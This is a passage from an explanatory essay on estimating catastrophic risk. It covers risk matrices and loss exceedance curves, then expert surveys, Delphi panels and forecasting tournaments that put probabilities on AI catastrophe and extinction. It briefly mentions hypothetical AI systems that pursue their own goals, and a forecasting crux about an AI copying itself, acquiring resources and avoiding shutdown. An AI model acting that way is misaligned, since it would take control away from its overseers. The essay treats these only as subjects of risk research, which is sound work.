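Severe disasters are usually rarer than mild ones, but the example needs more than this negative correlation between frequency and severity. The events also have to lie along a particular line, and the matrix's boundaries have to fall in the wrong places. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), but every infection that the matrix rated "medium" had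 a higher calculated risk than every one it rated "low".

Vatanpour and colleagues produced a reversal only after fitting a curve to the data and generating four extra points from it. Two of these artificial risks were rated "medium" with values of 0.21 and 0.50, while a real virus rated "low" had a value of 3 in the data and 10 on the fitted curve. The test was small, and the severities were judgements that the researchers converted into powers of ten. It still suggests that Cox's worst case is less common than the correlation alone would imply.

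### What logarithmic scales repair

The blood study used bands that grew by a factor of ten, which probably helped. With five bands of 20 percentage points each, nearly every national emergency would be in the lowest band. The UK's logarithmic bands separate a 0.1% risk from a 3% risk and make it reasonable to add scores.

Risks in the same band can still differ widely. The Cabinet Office writes that a risk with a likelihood score of 3 is about five times more likely than one with a score of 2. That is true of typical cases, but the real ratio could be anything from just over 1 (1.01% against 0.99%) to 25 (5% against 0.2%). In the blood study, the "low" category covered a 1,000-fold range of risk.

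Including impact widens the range within each cell. A cell for 5–25% and £1–10 billion contains expected losses from £50 million to £2.5 billion. The neighbouring cell for 1–5%, with the same impact range, contains losses from £10 million to £500 million, so the two overlap between £50 million and £500 million. If risks are spread evenly across both cells on a logarithmic scale, the matrix will rank about 8% of pairs with one risk from each cell in the wrong order. That may be tolerable for a quick sort, but planners can't tell from the matrix which pairs are misordered.

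The top band has no upper limit. JPT gives the example of a company that labels every loss above $20 million "catastrophic". Its matrix would treat a loss just above $20 million the same as a $50 billion one, roughly the cost to BP of the Macondo oil blowout.

Adding scores doesn't quite work for the UK register either, because each impact band seems to be ten times the one below it, and each likelihood band five times. Moving a risk up one impact band and down one likelihood band leaves its total score unchanged but roughly doubles the expected loss.

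### High, or highly unlikely

Many matrices attach words to their scores, and some use only words. Wall cites research in which people gave very different meanings to the phrases used for probability categories, and treated probabilities below about 5% as if they were zero. On the UK scale, the three lowest likelihood bands are all below 5%, including the one for a national power outage.

The UK's 5–25% likelihood band has two labels, "High" and "highly unlikely". In its 2023 method, the Cabinet Office pairs each score with a phrase from the intelligence services' yardstick. Elliott Wilkes, a technology executive at a cyber security firm, told Professional Security that the government defines 5–25% as "highly unlikely". But in its 2026 guide, the government uses "highly unlikely" for a total failure of the electricity network, which has a likelihood below 5%.

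So "highly unlikely" can describe two different bands, and one of those is also "High".

### The case for keeping the matrix

Defenders of the risk matrix mostly accept the mathematical criticisms. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, argues that matrices keep workshops focused, produce quick results, show complicated data concisely and start discussions that are sometimes more useful than the rating. He also objects that critics study poorly defined matrices without considering the information people put into them. Cox himself recommended using matrices cautiously and explaining them carefully, not abolishing them. Vatanpour and colleagues similarly conclude that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

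But Talbot also gives one of the clearest examples of the problem. His matrix rates five hypothetical risks "medium", though their expected losses range from $9,000 to $10 million. Another risk, with an expected loss of $90,000, is rated "high".

Consistency is a weaker argument for using a risk matrix than speed. Vatanpour and colleagues report that Britain's National Health Service expects a matrix to give consistent results when staff from different professions use it, but they also quote the international standard on risk assessment, which warns of significant variation between raters. Discussing the scores isn't necessarily a good use of time, either. Wolters Kluwer, which sells risk management software, argues that people who debate whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 should instead be mapping possible accidents and checking that the critical safeguards work.

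Hopkinson (2021), in *The Risk Opportunity Risk Matrix Paradox*, finds it paradoxical that a technique with so many known faults remains so popular. Thomas and his colleagues found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. That doesn't prove that matrices make decisions worse, since a team without one might defer to its most forceful member. The usual excuse for using a matrix is that no numbers are available, but the UK register's departments start from percentages. They could rank risks by those and use the matrix only to display the results.

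Even with a better ranking, funding measures from the top of the list can miss the best combination, as Cox (2009) points out in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*. Suppose measures X and Y each save £100 million if hackers attack through a software supplier, which has a 50% chance, and otherwise save nothing. Measure Z saves £90 million if a different, independent event occurs, also with a 50% chance. A planner who can afford two measures and follows the ranking would choose X and Y, with a 50% chance of saving nothing. Choosing X and Z lowers the expected saving by only £5 million and cuts the chance of saving nothing to 25%. A cautious planner would therefore choose X and Z, even though Z ranks last.

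### Loss exceedance curves

The main alternative to a matrix is a loss exceedance curve, which shows the probability of losing more than a given amount in a year. Here is an invented example with three independent events, each of which can happen at most once a year. The last column multiplies the scores that the events would get on the UK scale, assuming that a loss of £1–10 billion scores 4 and a loss of tens of billions scores 5:

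| Event | Chance per year | Loss | Expected loss per year | Product of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional power outage | 10% | £1.5 billion | £150 million | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Water failure | 2% | £5 billion | £100 million | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| National power outage | 0.5% | £50 billion | £250 million | 3 × 5 = 15 |

The national outage accounts for half of the total expected loss but has the lowest product.

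To draw the curve, choose a level of loss and calculate the chance that the year's total exceeds it. For £3 billion, a water failure or a national outage would be enough, so the probability is 1 − 0.98 × 0.995, or about 2.5%. Three points on the curve look like this:

| Loss in a year | Chance per year | At least one such year in 2026–2040 |
|---|---|---|
| More than £1 billion | 12.2% | 86% |
| More than £3 billion | 2.5% | 32% |
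| More than £20 billion | 0.5% | 7% |

A government can compare the curve with the losses it is willing to risk, and see what a safeguard would achieve. If new equipment halved the chance of a national outage to 0.25% a year, the expected loss would fall by £125 million a year, and the last row of the table would fall by half. The matrix would not change, because the five-year likelihood would drop from 2.5% to 1.2%, which still scores 3.

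Real curves need many more events, so modellers usually simulate the events. Wall's example is earthquake damage to infrastructure over 20 years. The model draws a random number of earthquakes and a random strength for each, converts strength into damage and adds up the cost. After many runs, the share of runs in which the cost exceeds a given amount is one point on the curve. The method can also handle events that depend on each other, such as a power outage that shuts down the water supply, if the modeller includes the connection.

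The curve doesn't show how much risk is acceptable. In Wall's example, a manager who counts any cost above 20 units as a loss should look for ways to reduce the risk. Another manager, with the same attitude to gains and losses but a threshold above about 28, should conclude from the same simulation that there is no significant risk. Wall objects that the designer of a risk matrix makes this choice in advance by colouring the cells, although it belongs to the person responsible for the decision.

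A curve is also only as reliable as the probabilities used to draw it, and the part that matters most for catastrophes usually has the least data. A smooth line could make a guess look like a measurement, so a modeller should draw several curves, one for each plausible set of assumptions.

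## Surveys and structured panels of experts

A loss exceedance curve requires probabilities as inputs, and AI has caused no catastrophes from which to calculate them, so researchers ask specialists. Some send one questionnaire to thousands of people. Others run a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts answers anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after seeing what the others wrote. The panel that estimated a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 used this method.

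### Three rounds with 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues accepted anyone with at least two years in a relevant job, such as AI safety research or AI policy, or with at least three substantial publications on AI risk. They invited 826 people, found through a database and nominations by other experts, and 163 took part. The other 109 panel members seem to have come through professional networks and a public form where people could nominate themselves. The panel covered 37 countries, but 79% of its members were in Europe or North America.

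The experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk, from toxic content to systems that pursue their own goals. Each expert estimated probabilities only for risks in their own field, so the number of raters for each risk ranged from 34 to 163.

MIT FutureTech, a research group that worked on the study, has published the question. Experts divide 100 points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely they think each is over the next five years. An expert who gives 10 points to catastrophic harm is estimating its probability at 10%.

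Each expert did this twice, once for each of two scenarios. The "business as usual" scenario assumes no new AI-specific safeguards, and the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario assumes that companies and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description short because they feared that details, such as a share of GDP, would influence the answers. They accept that experts may therefore have imagined different policies.

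The first round took place in September 2025. In October the experts saw charts of one another's answers and anonymous comments, with AI-written summaries, and could revise their own answers. They did the same in November, and 214 of the 272 completed all three rounds. The form was already filled in with each expert's previous answers, which saved time but made it easiest to leave them unchanged.

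These are the five risks that the panel rated most severe. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals:

| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
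| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | over 5% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had a mean of at least 10%. With mitigations, five still exceeded 10%, and none fell below 5%.

Saeri and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrapping. A computer repeatedly draws a new panel at random from the real one, picking some experts more than once and others not at all, and calculates each new panel's mean. The interval covers the middle 95% of those means. It measures how much the figure depends on which members of this pool happened to answer, but not whether the whole pool is too worried or too calm. Even so, the intervals overlap so much that the order of the top four is uncertain. The interval for false information also extends below 10%, so the count of "18 of 24" is less certain than it looks.

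The panel didn't estimate the chance that at least one of these risks would lead to a catastrophe. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the experts gave AI systems a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm, but 10% was the cut-off for individual risks. The panel's figures imply a total of at least 21.5%, its estimate for the most likely risk. If 18 risks had a 10% chance each and were independent, the total would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%, but these risks are far from independent. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and competition between developers makes several of the other risks worse.

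### Means, boxes and thresholds

A few very high answers can raise a mean a lot. In an invented example, 60 experts out of 100 give catastrophe a 2% chance, 25 give it 30% and 15 give it 85%. The mean is 21.5%, but the median, or middle answer, is 2%. The real panel also disagreed sharply about how many points to give the catastrophic level, and Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement where there is no historical record, as with dangerous capabilities.

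Someone who thinks each of the 100 experts is equally likely to be right should use the mean and give the catastrophe a 21.5% probability, but a typical expert doesn't believe that figure.

The five levels may have influenced the answers too. In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found that people mostly overlooked causes that weren't listed. They asked people how often various problems would stop a car from starting. One group saw six named causes and "all other problems", to which it gave 7.8%. Another group saw the same list with three of the causes removed. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47%, but this group gave it only 14%.

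Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed a more general explanation, that people start by giving every option on the list an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little. Their answers therefore depend on how the researcher divides the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrinks as people know more about the subject, but that even leading experts in decision analysis are prone to it.

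With five levels, the equal share is 20%. Let w be the weight that an expert unknowingly gives to it:

stated probability = w × 20% + (1 − w) × actual belief

If w is a quarter, an expert who believes catastrophe is impossible writes 5%, and one who believes it has a 5% chance writes 8.75%. That could explain why no risk fell below 5% even with mitigations, though genuine worry could also explain it. It could also account for some of the 18 risks at 10% or more, because an expert who believes the chance is 6.7% would write 10%.

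But the pull toward an equal share can't explain the 21.5%, which is above the equal share, so in this simple model the pull would have lowered it slightly. Saeri and colleagues could test for the effect by giving half of a future panel a scale with the top level split in two, such as 1–100 million deaths and more than 100 million. If the two parts together got many more points than the single level got from the other half, the form's design would account for some of the total.

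The threshold is a bigger problem, because an outcome could be rated catastrophic for one kind of harm even if it was mild in every other respect. The severity scale covers ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, damage to infrastructure and loss of privacy. MIT FutureTech notes that if several kinds were possible, experts had to use the highest level that any of them reached.

Some of the catastrophic examples are much milder than others. For infrastructure, the scale's example is "multiple countries without power". Spain and Portugal both lost power in April 2025, and most customers had it back within a day. An expert who took the example literally would have to put a similar blackout caused by AI on the same level as a million deaths.

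The top level of the financial scale is described as "economic collapse" but starts at $100 billion, which is about 0.02% of world output over five years. An expert who relied on the dollar amount could easily expect job losses or the energy use of data centres to cause a "catastrophe", while one who relied on the words would require something like a global depression. The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

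A more recent panel defines at least one of these harms more precisely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a roughly 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. The question uses the Economist Intelligence Unit's published Democracy Index, so anyone will be able to check the answer. Experts could disagree about whether the Delphi scale's "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" had happened, even after the fact.

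### One million deaths and 800 million

Saeri and colleagues compare their results with those of forecasting tournaments, mainly the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, in which specialists and generalist forecasters debated their estimates. The tournament figures they cite, 0.01–0.35% by 2030, are about 60 to 2,000 times lower than the panel's 21.5%. They attribute the gap partly to the threshold, which was 800 million deaths in the XPT.

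The difference in thresholds alone could explain most or all of the gap between the XPT's estimate and the panel's. The XPT's threshold is 800 times the panel's, and the chance of a disaster that kills more than D people often falls roughly in proportion to 1/D^a, where a is a constant that depends on the kind of disaster. If a is 0.5, roughly what Aaron Clauset found for wars between states in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), a 21.5% chance of more than 1 million deaths implies a 0.8% chance of more than 800 million. If a is 1, it implies a 0.03% chance.

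This doesn't prove that the two groups agree. The value of a for AI disasters is unknown, and the 21.5% covers more than deaths. The XPT forecasters also answered before ChatGPT came out, and didn't have to assume that safeguards would stay as they were. A direct test would be to ask one panel about both thresholds in the same survey.

Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled generalist forecasters do, and that their panel has no record of accurate prediction. Their paper presents the percentages only as the panel's beliefs. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's public summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states in a heading that 18 of the 24 domains "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, which sounds more like a measurement.

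### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

AI Impacts asks many more people, but only once in each edition. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. It gives different respondents different versions of a question to see whether the wording affects their answers.

The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations was 56 years in the 2024 edition of the survey and 69 years in the 2023 edition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2,778 researchers in the 2023 edition gave even odds that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first.

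In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment using four wordings. The median estimate was 10% for one wording and 5% for the others, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its method. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) gives the share of respondents who put the chance at 10% or more as 37.8–51.4%. That range runs from a sizeable minority to a majority, so a journalist could have reported either from the same survey.

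AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported a median probability of 10% for disaster because humans fail to control AI, which AI Impacts called "weirdly more" than the median of 5% for disaster from AI in general. The first event is one way for the second to happen, so it can't be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. But if respondents had reasoned carefully from the general to the particular, the medians would probably have been the other way round.

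In the December 2024 edition, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, the median for the general question was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few respondents change their minds. Portfolio reports that 51% of the answers to three versions of the question were 10% or higher. If 2 in every 100 respondents had written 5% instead of 10%, the combined median would have been below 10%, while the mean would have fallen by only 0.1 percentage points. The researchers seem to have become somewhat more worried, but the doubling of the median exaggerates the change.

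The researchers also disagree widely. In the same edition, a quarter of them put the probability at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That is a little strong, since the middle half of respondents, at 1–25%, considered the risk neither negligible nor certain.

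In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some critics argued that asking researchers for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Portfolio cites a separate study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, and only 3% named existential risk as their main one. The results are compatible, because someone can think that extinction has a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes, which already exist.

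Answers to questions about policy are just as sensitive to wording. AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. In the 2024 answers, 34% chose a slower pace than the current one and 34% a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, but slowing only the most advanced AI is also a narrower proposal than slowing all AI.

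### Who answers

AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses for the 2024 edition of its survey and received 2,052 responses (10%). After removing people invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580. The survey can't show whether those who didn't respond have similar views.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano considered the effect of response bias in a comment on a forum post about the survey before the one reported in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). If people worried about extinction were three times as likely to respond, the share who gave it at least a 10% chance might really be 20%, not 40%. The same calculation lowers the 2024 paper's figure from 51% to 26%. If the unworried were three times as likely to respond, the true figure would be 76%. There is no evidence of a bias this large in either direction. For the 2023 survey on which the paper is based, AI Impacts paid respondents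 and revealed little about the topics beforehand, which should have reduced any bias.

Both surveys include few people from the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and these companies now publish fewer of them. In the Delphi panel, only 9 people said they worked for such a company. Employees may know of dangers or safeguards that outsiders don't. They also have a financial interest in the answer, so including more of them would add both information and bias.

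People who volunteer to assess a danger may be more worried about it than their peers, and Saeri and colleagues list this as a weakness of their panel. The Harvard audience in the first section, who had come to hear a talk about extinction, are an extreme case. Kestin and Soares found that the audience's median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range after about an hour of talk and discussion. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

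### Percentages, odds and very small numbers

The form of the answer matters most for rare events. In *Judged Lethality*, Fischhoff and Donald MacGregor (1983) asked people how deadly various illnesses were. For influenza, they asked one group how many of every 100,000 people with the illness die. They told a second group how many people had died and asked how many had fallen ill and survived. They told a third group how many had fallen ill and asked how many had died. Converted to deaths per 100,000 cases, the three groups' average answers were 393, 511 and 6. The true figure was about 1.

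These people all had roughly the same knowledge of influenza. Most had a vague sense that it rarely kills, and the number they gave depended on the question.

The effect can be much larger for extinction. In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the XPT, described an experiment with members of the public. When asked for a percentage, participants gave a median estimate of about 5% for human extinction by 2100. When asked for odds and shown some unlikely events for comparison, they gave a median of about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

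The lower number may not be the more considered one, even though people had more help in producing it, because the comparison events may have pulled the answers down. If every event on a list has a chance of about one in a million, one in a million starts to look like a normal answer. A box for a percentage pushes answers up, since the smallest whole number above zero is 1% and most people don't think of writing 0.0001%. The Delphi study's 100 points have the same drawback, though it matters less for an event that the experts consider fairly likely.

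Some people who give a near-zero probability in a survey mean "impossible", while others are only rounding down. To separate them, Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Jürgen Maurer (2011), in *Assessing Small Non-Zero Perceptions of Chance*, used a follow-up question. They asked people about their risk of catching and dying from swine flu, then gave anyone who answered between 0% and 1% a second question with finer options in that range. This method doesn't help with people who answer 5% to express a vague possibility.

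Surveys could also ask each expert for the same probability in two formats and point out any contradiction. An expert who answers 1% in one format and 1 in 100,000 in the other would then have to decide which to keep. None of these methods can establish the correct probability of extinction because, unlike for influenza, there is no outcome to check it against. For now, a survey's estimate of a very small probability is hard to interpret without knowing the exact answer format.

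### The IDEA protocol

IDEA is a version of the Delphi method in which the experts talk to one another. The name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", and Victoria Hemming and colleagues (2018) describe the steps in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation Using the IDEA Protocol*:

1. Each expert reads the question and the background material, and answers alone. For a probability, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, and only then a best estimate. For a quantity such as the number of households without power, the expert also states how likely the true value is to fall between the two limits.
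2. A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers without names. The experts compare their evidence, look for reasons why they might be wrong, and clear up any differences in how they understood the question. They don't have to agree.
3. Each expert privately gives a second set of answers.
4. The facilitator combines the second answers mathematically, usually as a simple average.

Asking for the limits first is meant to keep people from picking a number and adding a narrow margin around it. Collecting the first answers privately stops a senior or talkative member from influencing everyone at the start. In the discussion, members can then catch misunderstandings that they might miss in charts and written comments. In the Delphi study, experts might have found out by talking that one was thinking of a million deaths and another of a $100 billion loss.

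Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA in *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol* (2018). They split 76 people into eight groups, which estimated 14 future measurements and events on the Great Barrier Reef. When checked against the results, the combined estimates were almost always better than individual ones, and the discussion and second round had improved both. This is good evidence for using IDEA on questions that are answered within a year or so, but weaker evidence for using it on AI catastrophes, because discussion can lead a group to a wrong estimate that no outcome ever corrects.

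AI risk researchers have started to use the protocol. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses it to estimate the separate steps of scenarios such as AI-assisted cyber attacks. Few people know both AI and a given field of risk well, so the paper also tries out language models as estimators, after comparing their results with those of human experts.

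A panel of language models would probably look very precise, but the models aren't independent experts. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that the middle 90% of estimates from 241 models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among the AI researchers.

### Cooke's method

A simple average gives the best and the worst expert the same influence. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed testing the experts first and giving more weight to those who do well.

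The organiser writes test questions on the panel's subject, often about ten or twenty. The organiser knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. A panel on power failures might estimate how many customers lost power in a certain storm. For each question, an expert gives three numbers that they judge the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below. These numbers divide the possible values into four ranges, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

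Let N be the number of questions, pᵢ those expected shares, and sᵢ the shares of true answers that actually fell into each range. The mismatch is

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. Cooke calculates it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is excellent, and a score near 0 means that a perfectly calibrated expert would very rarely have a mismatch this large.

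An expert could do well on this test by giving enormously wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and the method can exclude anyone whose calibration is below a chosen minimum. Here are three invented experts who have each answered 20 questions:

| Expert | True answers within the 5–95% range | Calibration | Information | Share of the total weight |
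|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | 18 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 86% |
| Farid | 14 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Grace | 10 | 0.0001 | 2.5 | under 0.1% |

Grace gives the narrowest ranges and would probably sound the most authoritative in a meeting, but her answers get almost no weight because the truth falls outside her ranges half the time, when it should do so only a tenth of the time. The organiser then uses these weights to combine the experts' answers to the real question.

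The weights could reward luck on the test questions. Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) checked for this across 33 professional studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*. They calculated the weights from 80% of the test questions in each study and tested them on the rest. Weighting beat a simple average in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combines calibration and information. If the two methods were equally good, weighting would win in at least 26 studies about once in 1,000 times.

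The improvement came from narrower ranges. On the questions held back for testing, the weighted answers were about twice as informative as the simple average but less well calibrated. That suits an engineer who needs a usable estimate better than someone who mainly fears an outcome outside the range.

In an earlier, less favourable check, *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method*, Clemen (2008) found that weighting won in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke invented the method and helped to write the more positive study, so further tests by other people would be useful. Weighting probably helps when the test questions closely resemble the real one.

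Such questions are easy to find for power grids but not for AI catastrophes, since none has happened yet. An organiser could ask about next year's reported AI incidents or losses from cyber attacks, but an expert who predicts those well may have no special insight into whether people will lose control of a more capable system. The test would be more useful for the lower levels of the Delphi scale, because incidents with up to 99 casualties or losses of up to $100 million are common enough to show within a few years which panel members had judged them well.

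## Forecasting tournaments and how forecasts are combined

An organiser can recruit people who already have a record of accurate forecasts, rather than test experts on a few questions. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for the XPT, the tournament that ran from June to October 2022 and produced the low estimates cited in earlier sections. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, generalists who had forecast accurately on short-range questions. The other 80 were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general.

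### The XPT's design and results

Participants first made their forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams that contained only superforecasters or only specialists. In the third stage the organisers mixed the teams, and in the fourth each team also read another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts as they went, and they competed for prizes for both accuracy and persuasive written reasoning.

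The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The median specialist gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

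| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The XPT had no question about 2040, but a straight line between the 2030 and 2050 figures puts the probability of a catastrophe by 2040 at about 0.4% for superforecasters and 2.7% for AI specialists. The ratio of the specialists' estimate to the superforecasters' falls from 35 for a catastrophe by 2030 to about 6 for one by 2100.

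Different expectations about when advanced AI will arrive explain only part of this disagreement. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' from 2% to 6%. The specialists' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from nine times. Most of the disagreement was therefore about how dangerous such AI would be, although only about 20 specialists answered these questions and the second question defined extinction less precisely.

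The superforecasters thought AI risk deserved attention despite their low estimates. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Why four months of argument changed little

Neither group moved much towards the other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be strange if the participants were ideal reasoners, who would normally adjust their estimates on learning that a well-informed person disagreed by a factor of ten. They suggest that people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, especially when they can't be proved wrong for decades. They also found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how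 worried everyone else was.

The first of those findings is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who honestly believes that the danger begins with much more capable AI would also give low probabilities for 2024 and high ones for 2100. That belief is a less likely explanation for overestimating other people's concern.

Readers commenting on the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten most of what he had read. He described his team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. The specialists also weren't typical of their fields, since about 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where extinction risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

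The institute then tested whether closer contact would reduce disagreement. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were very concerned about AI, for the study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The participants read background material, debated online and held about 35 video calls of an hour each, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The event they forecast was an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

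The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions weren't the only cause of this small convergence. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 candidates, made quick forecasts on 33 and studied four in depth. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction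 of about 5%.

That sounds like a failure of imagination, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests that no single question could have done much better, because people who had such a question would already disagree less. The algebra supports this. Let a and b be two people's probabilities of catastrophe, and suppose both think the crux has probability p. Write a₁ and b₁ for what they would believe if the crux happened, and a₀ and b₀ for what they would believe if it didn't. Each person's present belief is the weighted average of the two, so

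a − b = p(a₁ − b₁) + (1 − p)(a₀ − b₀)

The right-hand side is the gap they should expect once the crux is settled, provided the same person remains more worried, and it equals their current gap. A crux can be expected to bring two consistent people closer together only if they disagree about whether it will happen. In the XPT, the specialists and superforecasters often agreed about the near future of AI.

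A crux can still change one person's estimate a lot. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone with an estimate of 25% who sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower it to 6.2%. If the event didn't happen, her estimate would rise to 29.7%. But the concerned participants' best cruxes were about whether researchers learn to control AI systems' goals, while the sceptics' were about new lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. Participants in each group would also have changed their estimates if their peers in that group had changed their minds.

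Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100 (90% among sceptics, 88% among the concerned). They also gave fairly similar probabilities that AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make most lives miserable within the next thousand years (30% among sceptics, 40% among the concerned). But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force in the world was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

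Rosenberg and colleagues chose people because they disagreed, so the results don't show how far a typical expert would move. People can be stubborn in disputes about other subjects too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had collaborated with their opponents this way said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

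### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

A tournament can pay for accuracy on questions that are settled within a few years. For questions about the years after 2030, the XPT used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and specialists would forecast. Participants scored higher when those predictions were closer to the others' actual forecasts.

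The idea is that if everyone else is trying to work out the truth, the best way to predict their answers is to work it out too. The method also lets the organiser pay people immediately. Its weakness is that nobody is penalised for an error that both groups share.

Here is an invented example. The evidence, properly understood, supports a 10% chance of some disaster, but both groups have relied on the same faulty model and their medians are 1%:

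- Hannah has noticed the fault and believes 10%, but she knows that the others haven't, so she predicts 1% and gets a top score.
- Ivan trusts the model, also predicts 1%, and gets the same score as Hannah.
- Julia has noticed the fault and assumes that the others have too. She predicts 10% and gets a bad score.

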